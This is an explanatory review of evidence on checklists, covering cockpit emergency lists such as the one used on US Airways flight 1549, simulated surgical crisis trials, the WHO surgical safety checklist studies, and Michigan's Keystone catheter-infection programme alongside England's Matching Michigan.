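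A checklist may also take longer than the emergency allows. Swissair flight 111 crashed in 1998, about 20 minutes after the crew noticed a strange smell. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more. In 1988, a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and the crew landed it 13 minutes later. In that time they did all or much of 17 checklists but opened the handbook only once. The checklists still helped this crew, mainly because the pilots had learned them beforehand.

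Completing a checklist may not solve the problem, and few checklists include advice on what to do then. In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 completed every relevant checklist for a fault in the tail's trim system and then kept experimenting, which apparently made the aircraft harder to control. It crashed into the Pacific. Working from memory is risky too. In 1996, a flight engineer on a Boeing 727 dealt with an air-conditioning fault without consulting the checklist and opened a valve that should have been closed. The cabin rapidly lost pressure, and the engineer, the captain and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness.

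### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at 2,818 feet, shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. At least two large birds went into each engine, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain took the controls 12 seconds later and then called for the dual-engine failure checklist. The first officer, who had only just finished training on the A320, remembered that the back cover of the handbook gave the checklist's page number, and he already had the checklist out.

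The first officer of US Airways Flight 1549 began reading the emergency checklist 39 seconds after the aircraft struck birds. Just under three minutes later, the aircraft came down on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Readers can compare the checklist's main items with the crew's actions in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

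| Item, in the order of the list | What happened |
|---|---|
| Switch on engine ignition | Captain had already done it from memory |
| Set thrust levers to idle | Done |
| Fly at 300 knots to restart the engines | Impossible, as the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots |
| Decide where to land | Captain did this while flying |
| Check emergency power, tell air traffic control, reset a flight computer | Done |
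| If no restart after 30 seconds, turn both engine switches off, wait 30 seconds, turn them on | First officer tried one engine at a time, without success |
| Start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator engine | Not reached, but captain had started it 10 seconds after the birds struck |
| Parts 2 and 3: gliding speed, flaps and landing on water | Not reached |

Airbus had designed the list for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The first part alone included three 30-second waits, which would have used about half the time the first officer had. The last part required the crew to set the flaps for a water landing before descending to 3,000 feet, but the aircraft was already below that when the birds struck.

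The list was three pages long partly because Airbus had added the instructions for landing on water, which were on a separate list until 2005. Airbus merged the lists because crews in earlier accidents had found it hard to jump between them. The merged list omitted a step for silencing the ground-proximity alarm. On flight 1549 this alarm sounded repeatedly and blocked the low-speed warning while the captain was flying more slowly than intended. The low speed contributed to a hard landing. Restoring the missing step would not have helped this crew, however, because they never got that far down the list.

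The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were still burning fuel but were too damaged to recover. The crew could not have known this, because no engine on the market could indicate what kind of damage it had suffered. The NTSB found that the crew had followed company procedure and chosen the most suitable checklist available.

It also found that starting the auxiliary power unit early was critical, because this maintained electrical power and kept the computer's stall protection working. The crew would not have reached that step if they had followed the list in order. But the case is weak evidence for departing from lists in general, because the flight engineer on the 727 also acted from memory and made a mistake.

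The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for low-altitude failures. It also wanted designers to consider "gates", which let a crew skip steps under certain conditions. For example, a gate could send a crew below 3,000 feet straight to step 27. Training also needed to change, because when US Airways pilots practised this failure in a simulator, it began at 25,000 feet and one engine always restarted, so they never had to land without power.

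### Crisis checklists in simulated operating rooms

In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues published a randomised trial of emergency checklists for surgery. In a simulated operating room, 17 operating-room teams from one academic and two community hospitals faced 106 crises in total, including cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Each team had checklists for half its scenarios and worked from memory in the others, and the order of the two conditions was randomised. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams matter much less.

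The teams missed 23% of life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the lists, and every team did better with the lists. After adjustment for hospital, scenario, practice and fatigue, the risk of missing a step with a list was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42).

In *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*, a commentary on the trial, Hoffman describes a case without a checklist in which electrical pacing of a dangerously slow heart was delayed by more than 10 minutes because the chosen setting was too weak to work. Hoffman adds that stand-ins played the surgeons because few real ones volunteered. The results are therefore mainly about anaesthetists, nurses and technicians.

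These effects are large, but the lists presumably contained many of the steps that the researchers scored, so a team that read the card aloud and followed it was bound to do well. The trial shows that trained people forget steps they ought to know and that a card reminds them. Because the trial used mannequins as patients, it can't show how many lives the extra steps would save.

Later simulations mostly had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward, where the share of critical steps missed fell from 33% to 10%, and another in intensive care, where the number of key items done rose from 7 to 9. *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*, a 2025 study of 15 pairs of trainees, found that pairs with a poster or an app scored higher. But no pair in any group missed an essential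 step, so the aids improved care that was already adequate.

*A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle* (van Haperen, Kemper and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 Dutch teams in four scenarios each and reported that teams missed 33% of critical steps without a list and 21% with one. The scenario without a list always came first, which weakens this evidence because practice may account for part or all of the gain. In the second and third scenarios, teams with lists missed 27% or 29% of critical steps, depending on the list's design. The overall 21% is lower than both figures, so it probably comes largely from the fourth scenario, when the teams had had the most practice.

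### Whether anyone opens the list

In a simulation, researchers make sure the checklist is at hand, and participants know that something is about to go wrong. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) reports that the 2013 trial's researchers acknowledged it was unclear whether staff would do better in real emergencies.

*Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of anaesthesia staff at a Chicago hospital about real crises in the previous three to six months. The first was in 2016, and the second was in 2017, after the department had put laminated checklist cards in the top drawer of every anaesthetic machine and given lectures on them. Staff had used a checklist in 12 of 180 events before the change and 15 of 155 afterwards, a difference that could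 easily be due to chance.

The cards reduced the problem of availability, which staff cited as a reason for not using a list 50 times in the first survey and 17 times in the second. But the most common reason, that they already knew what to do or that a list wouldn't help, hardly changed (60 times, then 57). Such low use would cancel most of the benefit seen in simulators. If staff miss 23% of steps from memory and 6% with a list, but open the list in only one crisis in ten, they will still miss about 21% overall.

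That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the new set had no card for low blood pressure, low oxygen or an unexpectedly difficult airway, and about two-fifths of the reasons for not using a list concerned these problems. The survey also relied on memory, covered one hospital and is almost a decade old. Still, it is a much better guide to everyday use than a trial in which researchers supply the list.

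A trial that counts deaths in real emergencies would be hard to run because the emergencies are so rare. *Emergency Airway Management* estimates that all the ordinary ways of getting oxygen into a patient fail together in between one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 general anaesthetics. A hospital the size of the one in Chicago, with about 30,000 cases a year, would see at most three such failures annually. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* sets out a plan for a more feasible study, which would measure how emergency department teams perform with real patients.

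### Slowing experts, or misleading them

Critics object that a list can slow an expert who already knows what to do, or commit a team to the wrong diagnosis. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (2025) cites studies that reported both harms, along with distraction, extra workload and teams picking the wrong aid.

The trials give little support to the worry that checklists slow people down. Van Haperen and colleagues gave only half marks for a step done late, so any serious delay would have lowered the scores of teams with lists. Arriaga's teams included senior anaesthetists, and every team missed fewer steps with the lists. But in these teams one person could read while others worked, as the first officer did on flight 1549 while the captain flew. The results may not apply to someone working alone, who would have to stop to read.

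Experienced clinicians also tend to look up one thing in a list, such as a drug dose, rather than work through it line by line. Novices gain more from following the steps in order. Chicago staff said that in 30% of the real events in which they used a list, they opened it only after taking the first critical steps. This resembles the flow-then-check method of routine cockpit lists, and it avoids most of the delay that critics worry about.

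The worry about wrong diagnoses is harder to dismiss. A team that stuck to the wrong list would have missed many steps on the right one. Arriaga's teams missed only 6% of steps, so this can't have happened often in that trial. But the trial would understate the risk if its simulated crises were easier to recognise than real ones, and Burian saw pilots choose the wrong list even in training. The cards in Arriaga's trial had a section headed "Have we considered?", which prompts a team to reconsider. To test whether that is enough, researchers would have to start teams on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and measure how long they took to abandon it, with and without a list.

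## The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a 19-item checklist for use in any operation. The surgical team goes through the items aloud at three points, and hospitals in many countries have adopted it. Deaths after surgery are much more common than airline crashes, so researchers could compare deaths with and without a checklist, which they could not do in aviation. Their results range from a halving of deaths to almost no change.

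### The three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the checklist's items. The pause before anaesthesia, called the sign-in, requires at least a nurse and an anaesthetist. The patient confirms their name, the operation, the part of the body and their consent, which guards against operating on the wrong person or in the wrong place. This is close to an independent check, because patients usually know where their problem is without reading the paperwork. The staff then confirm that someone has marked the site and that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also go over allergies, likely trouble with the airway, and whether fluids are ready if the patient may lose more than half a litre of blood. Mistakes in these preparations are much harder to correct once the patient is unconscious.

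Just before the first incision, the whole team stops for the time-out. They introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The patient can no longer help, so the team depends on the skin mark, the documents and the scans, which should be on display. If the booking form is wrong and everyone reads from it, this second confirmation is primed by the form and may repeat the error. The surgeon then says how long the operation should take, how much blood the patient may lose and which steps are critical or unusual. Anaesthetists and nurses add their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past 60 minutes, to prevent wound infections.

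The sign-out takes place before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse reads out the name of the procedure as recorded and confirms that the needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete, to make sure nothing is left inside the patient. The nurse also checks the labels on any tissue samples and asks about faulty equipment. The team then agrees on the main concerns for the patient's recovery, which ward staff might otherwise never hear about.

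Most of the items are flow-then-check, meaning the team confirms work already done, such as giving the antibiotic or counting the sponges. Others, such as having team members introduce themselves, are tasks the list adds. Hospitals also adapt the list to their own needs. For example, a Norwegian version has 20 items and one Danish department's has 28.

### Reminding people, or making them talk

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two ways in which the checklist might help. The checklist makes sure that staff carry out certain steps, such as giving antibiotics, which should reduce infections in particular. It may also improve teamwork, which should reduce complications of every kind. Operating theatres are hierarchical, and a junior nurse who sees a surgeon about to make a mistake may keep quiet or only hint, as first officers do with captains.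 The hope is that people who have already said their names and been asked for their concerns will find it easier to speak up.

There is good evidence that the checklist gets neglected steps done. In the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. Reminders were not the only cause, because three hospitals also moved the injection from the ward, where delays were frequent, to the operating theatre. In the Netherlands, staff using a much longer checklist called SURPASS could mark an item as intercepted when the checklist had exposed a problem, and they marked at least one item this way on 2,562 of 6,313 checklists (41%). The study's count doesn't show how many of these problems would have hurt anyone, or how many the staff would have noticed anyway.

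The evidence that the checklist makes people speak up is weaker. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) expected the safety culture in Norwegian operating theatres to improve, but found in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* that it did not. Staff did say that their teams could handle complex situations better with the checklist.

*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman et al., 2024) reports the results of a small Connecticut study that comes closest to separating the effect of the checklist from that of teamwork. Adverse events affected 23.6% of patients in 2,079 earlier operations, 15.9% in 246 operations after staff took part in team training, and 8.2% in 73 operations where they also used a checklist. This suggests that training people to communicate helps, and that the checklist adds something.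 But the 8.2% represents only six patients, and the study was not randomized.

### Eight hospitals and their critics

The study by Haynes and colleagues, which made the checklist famous, took place in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers first followed 3,733 patients aged 16 or over who were having surgery other than heart surgery. After introducing the checklist, which took between a week and a month, they followed another 3,955 patients in the same operating rooms. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The rates for each hospital imply about 58 deaths before the checklist was introduced and 31 after.

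The study used a before-and-after design because the researchers saw no practical way to randomise. Staff who had used the checklist in one operating room would have carried the same habits into the next.

Patrick Malone Law, a US law firm, summarises three objections on its website. One is the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better when they know they are being measured. Haynes and colleagues answer that the fall in complications was no different when they allowed for whether a data collector was in the room. This only partly answers the objection, because teams without a data collector in the room filled in the data sheets themselves and so knew about the study.

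Critics also found it implausible that such ordinary steps, many of them unrelated to the most serious complications, could nearly halve deaths, and they pointed out that hospitals which followed the steps more closely did not improve more. The figures for individual hospitals partly support this second point. At one hospital in a rich country, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured for 94% of patients, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better reminders can't explain that drop, because staff were already carrying out the steps for nearly every patient. Better teamwork, chance or some other change at the hospital might explain it.

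A hospital in a poorer country fits the checklist's theory much better, although its score for completing all six steps was zero in both periods because staff hardly ever did one of them, a formal examination of the airway. The share of patients who got their antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The published rates imply that this hospital alone accounted for more than half of the overall fall in wound infections and over a third of the fall in complications. Haynes and colleagues found that the combined result remained statistically significant whichever hospital they left out. But results differed greatly between hospitals, and one that already gives antibiotics on time should expect a smaller gain than the average.

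Outcomes may also have been improving already. Haynes and colleagues reasonably argue that a trend could hardly produce so large a change in less than a year. But Qaiser and colleagues later followed about 20,000 patients at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight hospitals, and found that outcomes improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist was introduced. The share of patients who died within 90 days was 4% before the checklist and 3% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A slow trend like this could explain part of a halving of deaths, but not all of it.

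### Two studies with better controls

SURPASS has nearly 100 items and covers a patient's whole stay, from admission to discharge, according to MJA InSight+ (2010). Its designers reasoned that more than half of surgical errors happen outside the operating theatre. In 2010 they published a comparison of six Dutch hospitals that adopted the checklist with five that did not. In the six that adopted it, complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Neither rate changed in the other five. Jenkins (2011), in *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes*, adds that complication rates had been stable before the checklist was introduced.

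This is stronger evidence than the eight-hospital study, because a national trend would have affected the comparison hospitals too. But the six hospitals were not chosen at random, and hospitals willing to work through 100 items for every patient may be unusually keen to improve. The result for SURPASS also may not apply to the WHO checklist, which has a fifth as many items and covers only the operating theatre.

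Haugen and colleagues ran a stepped-wedge randomised trial of the WHO list at two Norwegian hospitals in 2009 and 2010. Five surgical specialties began without the list. After three months one specialty started using it, and another joined every three or four weeks, in an order decided by drawing numbers, until all five were using it. Each specialty kept using the list once it had started. For part of the trial, some patients had the list while others on the same date did not, which lets researchers separate the effect of the list from other changes over time. They can also compare each specialty's results before and after it adopted the list.

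The specialties performed 2,212 operations before the list was introduced and 3,083 afterwards. The usually quoted fall in complications, from 19.9% to 11.5%, leaves out 820 of the later operations, in which the team did only part of the list or none of it. Excluding them loses some of the benefit of randomising, because teams may skip the list in the very emergencies that are likely to go badly. When every operation is counted, the later rate is 12.4%, still a large improvement. The 11.5% and 12.4% rates together imply a rate of about 15% in the 820 excluded operations, well below the original 19.9%. Either a partly completed list still helps a good deal, or something else also reduced complications.

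The types of complication that fell also raise doubts. Urinary infections fell by half, although no item on the list is aimed at them. Pneumonia also fell by about half, although the list addresses it mainly through one sign-in item, on the risk that the patient will inhale stomach contents. Wound infections, which the antibiotic item is meant to prevent, fell from 2.2% to 1.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Either better teamwork or a different mix of patients might produce this pattern. Orthopaedic operations, which had relatively few complications, made up 33% of the comparison group and 55% of the operations with a completed list. More patients in the second group also stayed awake under regional anaesthesia. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for time, the effect was about as large as before.

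A less obvious weakness is that the study covered only five specialties. Patients within a specialty resemble one another, so the 5,295 operations provide less information than the same number of independent operations would. Haugen and colleagues didn't allow for this in their calculations, so their margins of error are probably too narrow.

Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was much too small to show whether the fall was real, since reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 5,600 patients in each group, and the trial had around 2,000. Deaths dropped from 1.9% to 0.2% in the smaller hospital but hardly changed in the larger one.

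### Ontario, South Carolina and Scotland

In July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In a 2014 study, Urbach and colleagues compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

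South Carolina instead invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary twelve-step programme, which included adapting the list, testing it on a small scale, and watching and coaching the teams that used it. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* reports that the 14 hospitals that finished the programme handled nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery. Researchers compared them with the state's other hospitals.

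Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analyses records of every acute hospital admission from 2000 to 2014. It uses an interrupted time series, which fits a trend line to the years before a change and tests whether the line shifts or changes slope when the change is introduced. MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019) reports the main result, which appears below with the other studies' results.

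| Study | Comparison | Size | Deaths | Patients or operations with complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | Before and after | 7,688 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Netherlands (SURPASS), 2010 | Before and after, with five comparison hospitals | 7,580 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 15.4% to 10.6% |
| Ontario, 2014 | Before and after | 215,711 operations | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
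| Norway, 2015 | Randomised stepped wedge | 5,295 operations | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| South Carolina, 2017 | Hospitals that finished the programme against the rest | 14 hospitals in the programme | 3.38% to 2.84% (elsewhere 3.50% to 3.71%) | – |
| Scotland, 2019 | Time series | 6.8 million operations | Down 36.6%, to 0.46% | – |

The complication rates are not comparable between studies. The Norwegian rate included minor complications as well as major ones, and it started at five times the Ontario rate.

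Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's development, attributes the difference between Ontario's and South Carolina's results to how the checklist was introduced. According to The Hospitalist, he said that a mandate alone had not reduced deaths in Ontario, while voluntary adoption with light support had reduced them by 22% in South Carolina. On this view, Ontario's result reflects the effect of a mandate more than the effect of the checklist itself.

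Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8%, and the study covered enough operations to give a rough range of plausible effects. A simple calculation from the published figures puts that range between a slight rise in deaths and a fall of nearly a fifth. The results therefore rule out a halving of deaths, at least in the first months after hospitals adopt the checklist on government orders, but they are consistent with a smaller, useful benefit. Three months is also a short time for surgical teams to change their behaviour, although the eight hospitals in the 2009 study improved just as quickly.

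In South Carolina, deaths at the hospitals in the programme fell by 16%. The 22% figure evidently compares them with the other hospitals, where deaths rose by 6%. Monegain's *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths* reports that the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. That makes the comparison more convincing, but it can't show that the trends would have stayed similar without the programme. Hospitals that volunteer and then complete twelve steps are likely to have managers who are improving other things too. Gawande told the same audience that a checklist needs an environment where people are capable and motivated. If so, the programme partly selected the hospitals most likely to improve.

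That problem does not arise in Scotland, because every hospital took part. Infection Control Today's *Post-Surgical Hospital Deaths Decline After Launch of Surgical Safety Checklists in Scotland* adds that deaths fell only among surgical patients and not among those treated for medical conditions. A general improvement in hospital care is therefore an unlikely explanation, though an improvement in surgery alone could still explain the fall. A statement about the study carried by Medical Xpress (2019) says that the programme delivered the checklist alongside other surgical safety measures, so its effect can hardly be separated from theirs. Gawande and Haynes, who had helped to create the checklist, co-wrote the study. That is no reason to dismiss it, but it would have been more persuasive coming from independent researchers.

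### Ticked and done

A surgical team can tick every box without carrying out the checks, and a study that relies on hospital records cannot detect this. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues recorded video and sound of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room in 2021. They compared the items somebody said aloud at the right time with those ticked in the patients' electronic records.

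| Pause | Items done, on video | Items ticked, in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 57% | 92% |
| All three | 47% | 89% |

The video figure for the sign-out covers only the 36 operations in which the team did one. The team skipped it in the other nine, though the records list it as missing from only about three.

On average 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing during the checks. The rest were opening instruments, pulling on gloves or talking. Staff seldom paused to do the whole sign-in at once. They usually covered its items at different moments while preparing the patient, as colleagues came and went. When someone joined the team partway through an operation, nobody repeated the introductions.

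Møller and colleagues counted an item as missed if nobody mentioned it. Some of those checks may have been done silently, since an anaesthetist can see that the oximeter is on the patient's finger, so the true share of steps done is probably higher than 47%. But the rest of the team are supposed to hear each check and object if it is wrong, and they can't do that when it is silent. The staff had also agreed to be filmed, so their ordinary practice may have been worse.

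The layout of the list may be partly to blame. In this department it appeared only on the computer that holds the patient's record, and a single nurse ticked the boxes. Everyone else worked from memory, like the pilots who recited their checklist without taking out the card. The records also suggest that people ticked items in blocks. In 31 of the 45 operations nearly every box was ticked, while in the other 14 most of the sign-in boxes about anaesthesia and equipment were empty.

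The checklist is harder to complete in emergencies. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations. They had confirmed the patient's identity in 53% and marked the surgical site in 20%. An emergency team has less time for the checklist but probably needs it more, because its members may have just met and may know little about the patient.

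Incomplete use of the checklist may also help explain the results in Ontario. The province made hospitals publish how often they used it, which gave staff a reason to tick the boxes whether or not they did the checks. If Ontario's teams were doing about half of the items, as in Copenhagen, a small effect would be no surprise. This is a plausible defence of the checklist, but it remains a guess because nobody filmed the operations in Ontario. Even if it is correct, the critics have a point, because the results a hospital gets depend on how its own staff use the checklist, and those results matter more to patients than what perfect use could achieve.

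Incomplete use of the checklist doesn't always prevent improvement, either. Haynes and colleagues found that staff carried out all six measured steps for only 57% of patients with the checklist, up from 34% without it. Jenkins reports that staff in the Dutch hospitals completed a median of 80% of the items.

### Deaths, complications and wrong-site surgery

*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses of the checklist's effect on deaths, each of which found roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist. It rated confidence in all three as "critically low" using AMSTAR 2, a standard set of questions about how well a review was done. The reviews had combined results by unsuitable methods and had not properly considered whether studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The rating applies to the reviews, and the checklist may still work. But most of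 the underlying studies were observational, and one of the meta-analyses covered 11 studies whose results for deaths differed far more than chance would explain, so their average is not much use to any particular hospital.

Qaiser and colleagues reached a more confident conclusion because 12 of the 13 studies they reviewed reported fewer deaths. The exception was a Swiss hospital where the death rate rose from 4.3% to 5.8%, which may well have been chance. The 12 must include the Ontario study, although its fall in deaths could also have been chance. Counting studies this way gives a study of 200,000 operations the same weight as one of a few hundred.

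The checklist probably prevents some deaths in hospitals that put real work into introducing it. The halving of deaths reported in 2009 almost certainly overstates the usual effect, given how little changed in Ontario. A reduction of around a tenth would fit Ontario's figures and would have been too small for the Norwegian trial to detect. Better evidence may never come, since González Mariño advises against new randomised trials now that so many countries use the checklist, and recent work such as *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (2025), from a Croatian hospital, is about getting staff to follow it.

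The evidence on complications is stronger. The three meta-analyses found reductions of between 27% and 44%, and the Norwegian trial, which was randomised but had weaknesses, found a similar effect. The reduction in wound infections is the most convincing because it has a known cause. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which antibiotics given at the right time cut wound infections by between 33% and 88%, and the checklist clearly leads staff to give them on time more often. Hospitals that already give antibiotics on time have less to gain. The reductions in urinary infections and heart complications in Norway are harder to interpret, because nobody has shown how the checklist would produce them.

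Wrong-site surgery is the error that the checklist seems best suited to prevent, but it is so rare that none of the main studies measured it as an outcome. *Surgical checklists*, an article on the human side of their use, cites a count of more than 9,000 cases in the United States between 1990 and 2010, or about 450 a year, in which surgeons operated on the wrong site or patient, did the wrong procedure or left an object inside the patient. If surgeons operated on the wrong site once in 100,000 operations and the checklist halved that rate, a study would need nearly five million operations with the checklist and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

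The available evidence is about how often teams perform the check. In the eight hospitals, the share of operations in which the team confirmed the patient and site aloud rose from 54% to 92%. Møller and colleagues also observed that Danish teams confirmed the patient and procedure at the time-out more consistently than most other items. The check probably prevents some wrong-site operations, provided the site on the form is correct, but no one knows how many. The whole time-out in Copenhagen typically took only about 42 seconds. Of the American patients in that count, 6.6% died and about a third suffered permanent injury.

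## Checklists tied to coaching and measurement in intensive care and childbirth

Some hospital programmes try to ensure that staff carry out a checklist instead of just ticking it by adding measures such as a colleague who watches each step, supplies kept in one place, coaching, and regular data on patient outcomes. In Michigan, the rate of a common bloodstream infection fell by about two-thirds after intensive care units adopted such a package. In large randomised trials in Brazil and India, similar packages changed some of what staff did but did not detectably reduce deaths.

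A checklist helps a patient only if staff use it, using it changes what they do, and that change prevents harm. Researchers measured different steps in different programmes, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

### Five steps, and a nurse who can stop the doctor

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, cite an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in the United States, causing up to 28,000 deaths among intensive care patients.

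The Keystone programme in Michigan promoted five practices that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Staff should wash their hands, use full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer need.

A list only reminds people of these practices. Other parts of the programme made them easier to do and harder to skip. A nurse with the checklist watched each insertion and, except in an emergency, stopped the doctor if the doctor missed a step. This second check works much like an interlock, because the nurse sees the steps as they happen and can intervene before a missed one does any harm.

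Each unit also put everything needed for an insertion on one cart, so that staff did not have to fetch a sterile drape or do without one. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on the carts. Without that letter, many doctors would have reached the chlorhexidine item on the checklist without any available.

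Removing catheters promptly depends on somebody remembering to ask whether the patient still needs one, so teams discussed that question on their daily rounds. Staff also received their unit's infection count every month and its infection rate every quarter.

### What happened in Michigan

Keystone's results come from 103 intensive care units, which had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Pronovost and colleagues counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 2.3 in the first three months after units adopted it, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Using a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and type, they estimated the final reduction at 66%.

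The median infection rate fell from 2.7 to zero. A typical unit had only about two infections in its baseline period, so going a quarter without one was less dramatic than it sounds.

The study had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to join the programme and choose when to start. Forty units started immediately and eight others did not report baseline figures, so nearly half the units had no baseline rate. The researchers couldn't afford to observe insertions, so they don't know how often staff followed the five practices. The units were also introducing a daily goals sheet and a general safety programme, and these may have helped.

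Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to. Infection-control staff who did not work for the units counted the infections, so the people trying to reduce infections were not assessing their own results. The fall was larger, at 85%, among the 53 units with complete data. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower rates lasted for another 18 months.

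Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) report in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that two later studies with comparison groups also support the programme. In one, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although the difference in deaths within 30 days could have been due to chance. In the other, a randomised trial of the programme outside Michigan, infections fell faster than the existing trend would explain. The trial is the better evidence, and it makes it likely that the programme caused a good part of Michigan's improvement.

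### The sociologists' explanation

Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, call it a myth that Keystone succeeded because of a simple checklist, as journalists and others often claimed. Keystone had no standard checklist, because its leaders let each unit write its own as long as it kept the main principles.

They think much of the improvement came from social pressure. Forty units signed up at first, and others followed as it became awkward to stay out. Staff from different hospitals met at workshops every six months, spoke by telephone in between, and could compare their infection rate with everyone else's. At the workshops, they heard about Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Many intensive care staff had regarded these infections as a normal part of the work. The story made them seem shameful,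 and the differences in rates between units showed that staff could prevent them.

Nurses also needed support to use their power to stop a doctor. They feared that doctors would react angrily, and doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. The leaders asked senior doctors to invite challenges openly, and told nurses to telephone the programme team if a doctor insisted on going ahead. No nurse ever called, but some said that threatening to call worked very well. A few doctors called to complain that the programme was encouraging nurses to revolt.

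The nurse's signature on the checklist also showed who had done what. People tend to make less effort on a shared task when nobody can see their individual contribution, which psychologists call social loafing. Units faced similar scrutiny. If one failed to send in its infection data, the leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, though none withdrew.

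This explanation is a plausible reconstruction. Two of its five authors, Goeschel and Pronovost, had run the programme, and the other three relied on interviews with them, the programme's documents and general social theory. Nobody observed the units at work during the programme, so there is no way to tell how much each element contributed.

### Matching Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency tried to repeat the result between April 2009 and March 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan, which recruited more than 200 intensive care units. In adult units, the average infection rate fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final figure. In a simple before-and-after study, this would have looked like a success.

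But the units joined in four successive groups, so researchers could also observe units that were still waiting to join. Infections in those units were falling just as fast, and each new group started at roughly the infection rate the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace.

The most likely reason is that English hospitals were already improving. The government had pressed them for several years to reduce infections and had promoted almost the same catheter practices since 2007. One consultant said the only new thing in the programme was wearing a hat. However, the waiting units knew about Keystone and the practices they would soon have to adopt, so some of what looks like a background trend may be an early effect of the programme. The two can't be separated in the data.

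Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work. Staff in five said it had reinforced improvements they were already making, and those in the other 11 gave it little credit. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that someone should use the checklist during the insertion, and staff in only two consistently did so. Yet staff generally washed their hands well and routinely used chlorhexidine, including in the two units outside the programme. They had learned these practices by other routes and followed them without the checklist.

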